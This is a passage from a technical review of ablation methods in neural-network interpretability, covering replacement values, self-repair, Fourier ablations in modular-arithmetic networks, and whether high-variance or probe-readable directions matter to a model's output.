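| 1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage under resampling was small but statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). Under mean ablation it was not significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093), and under zero ablation it was slightly negative in the 410M and 1B models. Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

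The results do not support this very well. In the three largest models, the advantage was two to four times larger under mean ablation than under resampling, so the lack of significance cannot be taken to show that the advantage had disappeared. When the researchers added a band of even rarer words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three repetitions for every model. The sign changes under zero ablation are weak evidence too, because circuits in the 410M and larger models then got less than 0.4% of answers right, which left almost nothing to compare.

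Makou and colleagues are more careful in a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement. The 410M model had an own-band advantage of 1.9 points under resampling and 0.2 under zero ablation. Only the first was significant, but the difference between them was not (p = 0.22). They warn that a result can be significant under only one method even if the methods don't disagree. This warning also applies to their copying experiment.

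Their broader conclusion depends less on the replacement value. Edges found in only one condition helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own under resampling, and 66% to 96% as much under mean ablation. So with either replacement value, most of these edges' effect is not specific to a frequency band.

Changing the replacement value clearly reversed the result in one case. In the 70M model, with the same edges and prompts, adding those edges to the core raised accuracy on their own band by 12.2 points under resampling and 11.5 under mean ablation, but lowered it by 11.5 under zero ablation. A researcher who used only zero ablation would have concluded that the edges were harmful.

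### Self-repair

When researchers remove an important component, later components often partly restore the behaviour, as the backup heads do on IOI. This is called self-repair. If a head adds 5 to the logit difference and later components recover 2 when it is gone, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 3.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda published the most systematic study of self-repair, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, in 2024. They resampled components from general text and, according to Ahmad and colleagues, concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They identified two partial causes. First, ablating a component may reduce the norm of the residual stream, in which case the final normalisation scales up everything that remains. Second, a few late neurons counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated.

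Ahmad and colleagues argue that the late neurons illustrate a general limitation of single ablations. A single ablation measures a component's response at only one point, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on in an emergency from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore measured the response at several doses, on the scale where 1 is a neuron's normal value and −1 is its value on the opposite statement.

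They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then used the weights alone to select neurons, attention-head channels and singular directions whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth and falsity. Of these components, 81 come after a core neuron and can be affected by it.

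The researchers first set the core neurons to a chosen dose. In this altered model, they then replaced the later direction's value with the value it takes on the opposite statement when the core neurons are set to the same dose. The resulting drop in the verdict is that direction's contribution. Both runs use the altered model, so the direct damage from changing the core cancels out.

Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution followed a straight line:

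E(λ) = b + γλ

Here λ is the dose, b is what the direction contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range. Of the 68 directions with a reliable slope, 16 had a positive slope, which means they pass the core's signal on. The other 52 had negative slopes, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights.

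A counterweight can look like a repair when, for example, b = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model the direction contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, and at −1 it contributes 4. A researcher running the ablation would see the direction switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might call it a backup. But b and γ stay the same throughout. The same negative γ that makes the direction oppose the verdict in the intact model makes its contribution rise when the ablation lowers the dose.

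### What each ablation records

On this account, an ablation with dose λ raises a counterweight's contribution by |γ|(1 − λ), so the apparent amount of repair depends on the replacement value. When that value was a mean, the dose sometimes exceeded 5 in absolute value, on pairs of statements that a neuron barely distinguishes. Resampling from a balanced set of statements draws from either class with roughly equal probability. A value from the same class gives a dose near 1 and leaves the counterweight's contribution almost unchanged, while a value from the opposite class gives a dose near −1 and raises the contribution by about 2|γ|.

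If the line continued indefinitely, these differences would cancel over a balanced pair, because a fixed replacement value with dose λ on one statement has dose −λ on the other. The average rise would then be |γ| for any constant. But the response levels off beyond −1, so replacing with zeros and replacing with means can produce different measurements of repair, even on average.

This could explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported. If each resampled value delivers a different dose, even a regular response will look erratic. But Ahmad and colleagues did not rerun the earlier experiments, so they have not shown that varying doses caused that noise.

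The test on the IOI circuit used the Name Mover Heads L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, which earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict, had the steepest slope, at −0.886. The next steepest was −0.127, for a backup head. Most of the response therefore came from L10H7 no longer suppressing the answer, and the heads labelled as backups contributed much less.

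One head, L11H10, had a curved response. It reads the core largely through L10H7, and when Ahmad and colleagues set L10H7 to the same dose as the core, the response became linear. The dose from a standard ablation can also be uneven. Mean-ablating either of the two Name Movers gives a median dose of about 0, but the dose falls outside −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9.

The two accounts also differ over normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. But they replaced a signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas deleting a component often does. So normalisation could still matter more in the ablations that Rushing and Nanda studied.

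The evidence for standing opposition is good but narrow. It comes mainly from one task, with the verdict read at a single token, and the ratio of 52 to 16 partly reflects how the directions were selected. The doses held out for testing lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but don't rule out all other smooth curves. The results also don't rule out components that become active only after an ablation, like the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe. Measuring the later component at several doses can distinguish the two, because only a counterweight responds to small changes in the signal.

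## What does ablation in the Fourier basis show?

A Fourier ablation divides up how the state varies across inputs, whereas the ablations so far divide the state on a single input into neurons, heads, edges or directions. Researchers have used it mostly on modular addition, where a network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

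### Waves over the inputs

Suppose p = 4 and a neuron has the values (4, 0, 0, 0) on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites these values as a sum of waves:

f(a) = 1 + 2cos(2πa/4) + cos(4πa/4)

The first term is the average, the second completes one cycle and the third completes two. They add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 at a = 0 and to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 at a = 2. Unlike most functions, this one doesn't also need sine waves.

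Ablating the one-cycle wave leaves (2, 0, 2, 0). The neuron now responds identically to 0 and 2, but still responds differently to even and odd numbers. Ablating both waves leaves only the average, so mean ablation over all the inputs is the same as removing every frequency except zero.

Representing a neuron that responds to just one input takes every frequency in the Fourier basis. A wave of a single frequency, by contrast, varies over all the inputs.

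### Frequencies and directions

The states form a table H with one row per input and one column per neuron. Zero-ablating a subspace with orthonormal columns P changes each row separately and gives H(I − PPᵀ). Ablating a frequency changes each column separately and gives (I − FFᵀ)H, where the columns of F are that frequency's cosine and sine waves, scaled to length one. After a frequency is ablated, the new state on one input therefore depends on the states on all the others. An experimenter can run the model on all 12,769 pairs of whole numbers below 113, but not on every possible text.

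The two ablations coincide when each frequency has a plane of its own in activation space. With w_k = 2πk/p, we can write the state on input a as

h(a) = average + Σ_k [u_k cos(w_k a) + v_k sin(w_k a)]

where u_k and v_k are vectors. Ablating frequency k deletes one bracket. If the planes of different frequencies meet at right angles, mean-ablating the plane of u_k and v_k does exactly the same thing. If the planes overlap, ablating one of them also damages other frequencies. In the extreme case, a single neuron holds the sum of two waves. A frequency ablation can remove either wave, but ablating the neuron removes both.

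### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons adds modulo 113. For each of a few frequencies, the network does the following:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Each number becomes a point on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
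3. The output weights score every candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), and add up the scores from all the frequencies.

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. With only one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, but different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so summing the scores across frequencies separates the right answer more clearly.

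The network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). To test them, Nanda and colleagues wrote the logits as waves over a and b and set some of the waves to zero. Removing any key frequency raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all but 40 of the 12,769 Fourier components lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. That improvement makes no practical difference, since both losses are tiny compared with 4.73 for a uniform guess.

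No computation follows the logits, so these ablations describe the network's output, not the steps that lead to it. Nanda and colleagues also tested the activations of the network's 512 neurons. The output weights use almost only ten directions in the space of those activations, two for each key frequency. Keeping only the activations' components along those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than a uniform guess. The increase was almost inevitable, since the output weights use so little else. More informatively, the activations along each direction closely follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) for a single key frequency, which accounts for 93% to 98% of their variance. In this network, each key frequency therefore largely corresponds to its own pair of directions.

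### Restricted and excluded loss

Networks trained on this task often "grok", meaning that they fit the training examples early but get new examples right only much later, and rather suddenly. Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two measures that they could follow during training:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only their constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies.
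- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else.

The idea behind excluded loss is that a memorised answer applies to one input pair, so it should spread over many frequencies, like the neuron with values (4, 0, 0, 0). Removing the only five frequencies the general method depends on should therefore ruin that method but hardly damage memorised answers.

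For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on the key frequencies well before it got new examples right. Test loss dropped only in the next phase, as the penalty on large weights removed what was left of the memorised solution.

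The early timing alone would be weak evidence. Sivasankar (2026) points out in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* that memorisation also came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and that many signals unrelated to the general method would therefore come early too. Excluded loss is better evidence because it responds to the removal of particular frequencies, but we can only compute it once we know which frequencies the finished network uses.

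### Ablating neurons in the same kind of network

In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a single frequency, so the neuron basis is far from arbitrary. But many neurons share each frequency. For example, 44 neurons follow frequency 14, and if they contribute equally, zeroing one removes only about 2% of that frequency's signal. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore probably make the computation look distributed.

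He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why a single neuron matters so little. Their theory uses neurons that square their input. A neuron whose input wave has phase φ then adds an amount to the score of answer c that is proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets is useful, and the errors can be three times as large, so a single neuron's contribution is very noisy. The errors cancel across neurons because the neurons of each frequency have evenly spread phases, and removing one neuron hardly changes the result.

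Their network, which adds modulo 23, uses all 11 available frequencies, so it has no unimportant ones to remove. If the frequencies are equally strong and the phases perfectly even, the formula implies that the right answer keeps the highest score after we remove any one frequency. An accuracy test would then not show any single frequency to be necessary either. The Fourier basis makes a computation look localised only if the network uses just a few frequencies.

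Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, ablated both frequencies and neurons in networks that add modulo 31, with 15 frequencies and 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Removing the four strongest frequencies from the input weights left an accuracy of 0.44, while removing four random ones left 0.83. They had to remove 23 neurons to push accuracy below 0.5, even though they always chose the neuron whose removal did the most damage. The network therefore looks more localised in the Fourier basis if we count components (4 frequencies against 23 neurons), but more localised in the neuron basis if we compare shares (27% of the frequencies against 9% of the neurons).

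They then changed the training so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal. The new networks still added with waves, but accuracy now fell below 0.5 only after 61 neurons were deleted, and removing the four strongest frequencies left it at 0.73. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, likewise found that networks with the same Fourier features can differ greatly in how many weights they can lose, so the algorithm alone doesn't determine how localised a network looks.

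The results of ablation also depend on the replacement value. With another version of the training algorithm, 20 to 50 neurons were active on every input and added a constant to all the logits. Zero ablation made these neurons look very important, but setting them to their means changed accuracy by at most 0.003. In the Fourier basis, they mattered almost only at frequency zero, the constant component.

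### The clock and the pizza

A network can depend on a few frequencies and still use them differently from the algorithm above. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The other had constant attention, which adds the two embeddings with fixed weights, and used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

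Both place the numbers on circles, but the pizza algorithm works with the midpoint between the points for a and b. The midpoint's direction depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The scores are

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. But the pizza algorithm can't use a single circle to add numbers that are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network needs other circles to deal with such pairs.

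Ablating a key frequency breaks both the clock and pizza algorithms, so we can't use it to determine which one a network uses. A formula can also fit the logits well without describing the algorithm the network uses. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the logits, while the pizza formula explained 99%.

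Sager and colleagues measured this overlap on synthetic data. Clock waves explained 0.81 of the variance of artificial pizza logits, and pizza waves explained 0.81 of the variance of artificial clock logits. We can derive the figure from the formulas, which differ only by the factor g = |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The shared fraction is

(mean of g)² / (mean of g²) = (2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

and it is the same in both directions.

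More specific tests can distinguish pizza networks from clock networks. In the pizza network, the correct answer's logit depends strongly on a − b. Zhong and colleagues divided this logit's spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs, and got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Sager and colleagues' networks scored 0.976 to 0.990. Adding pizza waves to the clock waves explained at most another 0.0012 of the variance in these networks' logits, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza logits.

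This rules out the pizza algorithm for those networks, but it doesn't show that the clock formula describes them completely. The clock waves explained only 57% of the logit variance after ordinary training and 42% after equalised training, yet they were enough to classify every held-out pair correctly. The rest of the variation mostly differed from run to run, which Sager and colleagues take as a sign that the networks don't all share a second algorithm.

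Ablation can distinguish clock networks from pizza networks if we look at which inputs fail. Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of each network's embedding. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at certain values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the pizza network's accuracy was 91.4% and the clock network's was 100%.

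According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the inputs to the neurons of one frequency can form a disc or a torus, depending on how the neurons' phases for a and b are related. Removing the frequency would delete either shape.

### Group multiplication

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, a set of elements with an operation that can always be undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The waves used for clock arithmetic are its irreducible representations, and the irreducible representations of other groups play the same role. Each one assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements, and it can't be split into smaller representations.

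Networks trained to combine group elements use only some of these representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the selection varies with the random starting point. In the networks of *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), each neuron specialises in one representation, and the network learns the representations one at a time.

Two research groups have given different accounts of the algorithm. According to Sivasankar, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) found circuits built from irreducible representations, while Stander and colleagues (2024) described a coset-based algorithm for groups like S₅. A coset is a particular kind of block of elements, such as all the reorderings that move the first object to third place.

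Fourier evidence can fit both accounts. Suppose a neuron detects whether a reordering moves the first object to third place. Its values combine just two irreducible representations of S₅, a constant one and a four-dimensional one. A network made of such detectors would therefore look sparse in the Fourier basis, and removing the four-dimensional representation would break it. A network that multiplied the representation's matrices would also look sparse and break under the same ablation. A better test is to compare a neuron's values within one coset, because a pure coset detector gives every element of the coset the same value.

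### Subtraction and multiplication

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that frequencies did not divide cleanly into key and unimportant ones for subtraction, even though subtraction only changes a sign in the identities. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and split the logits into key frequencies, other frequencies and a residual that neither explained. The table shows the training loss after removing each part.

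| Removed from the logits | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Other frequencies | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Residual | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Other frequencies and residual | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

In subtraction, removing the other frequencies multiplied the loss by 40, but the loss stayed so small that few answers can have changed. Most of the increase came from removing the residual. A complete Fourier transform over both inputs reproduces the logits exactly, so the residual must consist of waves that the analysis did not count. These could include products of a wave in a and a wave of a different frequency in b. The result therefore depends on which waves the researchers listed as candidates, as well as on their choice of a Fourier basis.

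*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a cleaner result for both addition and subtraction. Keeping only the mean and five Fourier components of the MLP activations preserved the network's solution, while removing those five components lowered accuracy by 0.987 to 0.996. This result need not contradict that of Furuta and colleagues, who studied different networks, ablated the logits and measured loss.

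For multiplication, even the order of the inputs matters. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3. If we list the numbers in this order, multiplying them means adding their positions, so multiplication becomes clock arithmetic. Now take a cosine and sine pair of one frequency in this new order. In the usual order 0, 1, 2, …, the same pair spreads its strength exactly evenly over all the nonzero frequencies. (This follows from a classical result on Gauss sums.)

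Furuta and colleagues used the usual order and found that networks trained on multiplication use all frequencies about equally. A network with a single wave in the power order would produce the same pattern, so this result does not establish that the representation is distributed. Sivasankar compared the two orders in 60 networks trained on multiplication. In all 60, the activations reached a fixed level of organisation first in the power order. Even untrained networks score higher in that order, but when Sivasankar required an equal rise from the untrained level, it was still first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each of three values of p. The experiment measured activations without ablating anything, but it suggests that ablating frequencies in the usual order could miss a simple structure entirely.

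### Language models that add numbers

Language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, also appear to use periodic functions to do it. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that Fourier components of number representations were critical for addition in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three larger models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

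A Fourier transform of GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the first principal component of the states for 0 to 99 grew roughly linearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line with cosine and sine waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, giving nine functions in all. They call the result a generalised helix because a line and a circle together make a helix. They chose period 100 partly because we write numbers in base ten. A transform over 361 or 360 numbers contains no wave with a period of exactly 100, so even here the basis partly reflects the researchers' expectations.

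To test the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum such as a′ + b and replaced the state on the token a′ with the helix's approximation of the state for a. This removes everything about a's state that the helix fails to capture. The score is the rise in the logit of a + b. For comparison, they also patched in the true state for a and a version built from the first nine principal components. The table gives each method's best score at any layer of GPT-J.

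| Task | Whole state | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole state, and the principal components recovered 73%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the flexibility of its nine functions does not by itself explain the result. Removing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as removing the whole state. But the principal components did better on three of the other tasks, so the same number tokens seem to carry useful information that the helix misses.

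Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the clock algorithm. Their evidence for circles in the inputs and the answer is good. At some layers, a helix in a + b with nine parameters fits the final token's state better than 27 principal components do. How the models get from the inputs to the answer is less certain, because they could not isolate the multiplication of waves that the clock algorithm requires, and the pizza algorithm also starts with circles and ends with waves in a + b. They acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods the models use, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama 3.1 8B.

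Neuron ablations in GPT-J are also consistent with a Fourier account of addition, but they allow another interpretation. With 1% of the neurons intact and the rest mean-ablated, the model still completed 80% of the sums. The inputs to the intact neurons varied mainly with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. However, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described the arithmetic of such models as a collection of rules of thumb carried out by specific neurons. A neuron that fires only when the sum ends in 3 would fit both descriptions, because it follows a simple rule about the last digit and its Fourier transform contains waves with periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2.

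## Do high-variance or readable directions matter to the network?

Few networks have a known formula that suggests which directions to ablate, so researchers usually have to find directions in recorded activations. They often compute principal components and rank them by variance, or train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read some variable from the state and take the direction it uses. Neither method accounts for what later layers do with the state.

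A small example shows how badly this can go. Let t and u be independent signals, each +1 or −1, and let n be noise of +½ or −½. Suppose the state is

h = (10u, t, t + n)

and the network answers with the sign of the third coordinate, which always equals t.

| Coordinate set to zero | Share of the variance | Network accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First, 10u | 97.8% | 100% |
| Second, t | 1.0% | 100% |
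| Third, t + n | 1.2% | 50% |

The network uses only the third coordinate, but neither PCA nor a least-squares probe for t picks it out. The top principal component is the first coordinate, and the probe puts all its weight on the second, which holds t without noise.

To first order, ablating a direction v changes the score by (w·v)(v·D), where w is the gradient of the score and D is the displacement. Under mean ablation, the variance along v measures the typical size of v·D. A probe measures how well the state predicts a label. Ranking directions by variance or probe accuracy therefore doesn't take the gradient into account.

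### Small components that the network needs

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute two features that matter equally by design. Each input was a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Yet in the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

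When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. An analysis of only the top two components would therefore have missed half of what the network does. When the researchers removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

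How much variance a feature takes up depends partly on when the network learns it. Networks usually learn the easy feature first, and training them on the hard one first narrowed the gap in variance between the two without closing it. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less variance. But the bias doesn't always favour easy features. In some image classifiers, shape took up more variance than colour even though the networks learned colour first, so there is no simple correction for the bias.

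Whether a small component is needed can also depend on the test inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on the Dyck language, which consists of correctly nested brackets. They simplified the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which positions an attention head attends to, by projecting them onto their top singular vectors, which resemble principal components. When only four dimensions were kept, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on nesting patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

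They found a similar problem in models trained to complete Java code. One attention head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Reducing this head's queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 preserved 75% of the original model's correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. The low-variance dimensions seem to matter more when the model has to copy precisely in an unfamiliar setting. But there was no such gap for Java functions with deeper nesting.

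### Large components that the output ignores

GPT-2 is an extreme case. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that after the model's third block, two of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance. Keeping only eight dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, gave a perplexity of 3,441. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that projecting the final layer of GPT-2 small onto its top 32 principal components raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

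Because these tests remove more than 700 directions at once, they show that the discarded directions matter together, but not that the top components are unimportant. SliceGPT could delete low-variance directions with little loss in performance because it kept most of the dimensions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* provides more direct evidence. It found that the eight directions with the most variance moved the output a fifth as much as random directions did.

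*Variance Is Not Importance* explains the damage by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. But it also reports that sensitivity is about the same for all 768 dimensions. If so, importance would be proportional to variance, and the top components would be the most important. The damage makes more sense if the output is least sensitive to the directions that vary most, as the comparison with random directions suggests.

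A large component can still matter if the output doesn't read it directly. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that feed their state back into themselves at every time step. The output is z = w_out·x, where x is the state, so its size is

|z| = |ρ| · ‖w_out‖ · ‖x‖

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the output weights and the state. The state can't become very small without making the network unstable. If training starts with large output weights, ρ therefore has to be small, and the output comes to depend on directions with little variance. Schuessler and colleagues call such networks oblique, and those whose output follows the large components aligned.

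An aligned network and an oblique network both learned a task in which the output had to rotate clockwise or anticlockwise. In the aligned network, the top two principal components reconstructed the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In the oblique network, the top two reconstructed almost none of it (R² = 0.005), and a good reconstruction required eight. Activity along the oblique network's top two components rotated the same way for both directions of output.

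But when the researchers briefly pushed the oblique network's state along those top two components, the push disrupted the output for a long time. A push of the same size along the output weights changed the output more at first, but the network soon recovered. The large components sustain the activity that later produces the output, so their apparent importance depends on how long after the intervention we measure. This experiment added a disturbance rather than ablating anything, but an ablation just before the output would presumably miss the same indirect role.

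### Adding sensitivity to principal components

An obvious remedy is to include the gradient when choosing the directions. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, do this one layer at a time, working backwards from the output:

1. They compute the layer's principal components, drop those with almost no variance and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
2. They compute how strongly each feature in the next layer responds to each of these directions, for every input in a dataset. This gives a large matrix of gradients.
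3. They rotate the directions to match the singular vectors of that matrix, drop those that have almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

In the three-coordinate example, this method would drop 10u despite its large variance. The rotation should also reduce the number of connections between features in neighbouring layers.

The new basis worked fairly well on small networks. In five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the final layer's principal components included many directions that did not affect the output, while the new basis had none. In the middle layer, Bushnaq and colleagues counted about 14 irrelevant principal components across the five models, compared with 3 irrelevant directions in the new basis. But the new directions were not clearly better at isolating single Fourier frequencies.

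The clearest gain was in small image classifiers for CIFAR-10. The new basis needed fewer connections between layers to preserve accuracy, and it put the distinction between animals and vehicles into a single direction, while principal components spread it over several. Used as a classifier, that single direction in the final layer scores a random image from one group above a random image from the other 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the full model.

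In GPT-2 small, the method barely helped. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, as the principal components did, and most of the others were no easier to interpret. One of the four marked the first token, whose state is unusually large in GPT-2. That large state probably also accounts for much of the variance in GPT-2's top components. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis while raising the loss by less than 0.1, and the new basis was only slightly better.

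Measuring sensitivity lets us remove directions that no later layer uses, but it can't separate features if they outnumber the dimensions. The method assumes they don't, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for language models. Averaging over a dataset may also be a problem, since a direction that matters only for a few rare inputs will get a low score.

### Removing what a probe reads

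Researchers train a probe to read a variable they have already chosen. In the usual experiment, they then ablate the probe's direction and measure how much the model's performance falls. They often take a large drop as evidence that the model uses the variable and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated states. In the three-coordinate example, ablating the second coordinate makes the original probe useless, but a new probe can read t perfectly from the third, so the ablation did not remove t from the state.

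Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020. It trains a linear probe, projects out the probe's direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues used it for amnesic probing, which removes the subspace spanned by these directions while the model is running and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In the example, the first round removes the second coordinate and the second round removes the third, after which both the probe and the network perform at chance.

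Jiang applied both tests to small four-layer models with 128-dimensional states. They included transformers, two recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which also carry a running state from token to token. Each model learned one of three tasks:

- Parity: is the number of 1s so far odd or even?
- S3: what is the combined effect of a series of reorderings of three objects? There are six possible answers.
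- Dyck: how many brackets are open at this point? There are eleven possible answers.

Jiang removed one direction in each of 60 training runs, four for each of the 15 combinations of task and architecture. In 58 of the runs, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. For the transformer on Dyck, both probes scored 1.000, although the ablation had reduced the model's performance by nearly a third. A probe for several classes uses more than one direction, so Jiang also tried removing every direction that the original probe used, and new probes still recovered the accuracy.

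Jiang measured the damage as a relative drop:

relative drop = (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (intact accuracy − chance accuracy)

A value of 1 means the model is reduced to guessing. On Parity and S3, ablating a single direction gave drops of 0 to 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace gave drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations, while removing random subspaces of the same size gave drops of at most 0.039. The larger ablation indicated that the readable representation mattered, although the single-direction results had suggested it hardly did.

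These are some of the individual results. The last two columns use the full erased subspace, which Jiang capped at 100 directions.

| Task and model | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Drop, first 32 probe directions | Drop, 32 random directions | Drop, full subspace | Drop, random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 0.656 (0.5) | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.512 (0.5) | 0.368 | 0.000 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
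| Parity, LSTM | 0.859 (0.5) | 0.446 | 0.000 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| S3, transformer | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.491 | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Dyck, transformer | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Dyck, LSTM | 0.422 (0.091) | 0.571 | 0.281 | 0.857 | 0.631 |

### How far the reversal goes

The erasure was often incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations on Parity and S3, at least some runs reached the 100-direction cap before the probe fell to chance. For the LSTM on Parity, a new probe still recovered the answer with 85.9% accuracy, even though the model had lost almost all of its own accuracy. By Jiang's standard, this drop doesn't show that the model needed the variable, because the variable was still there.

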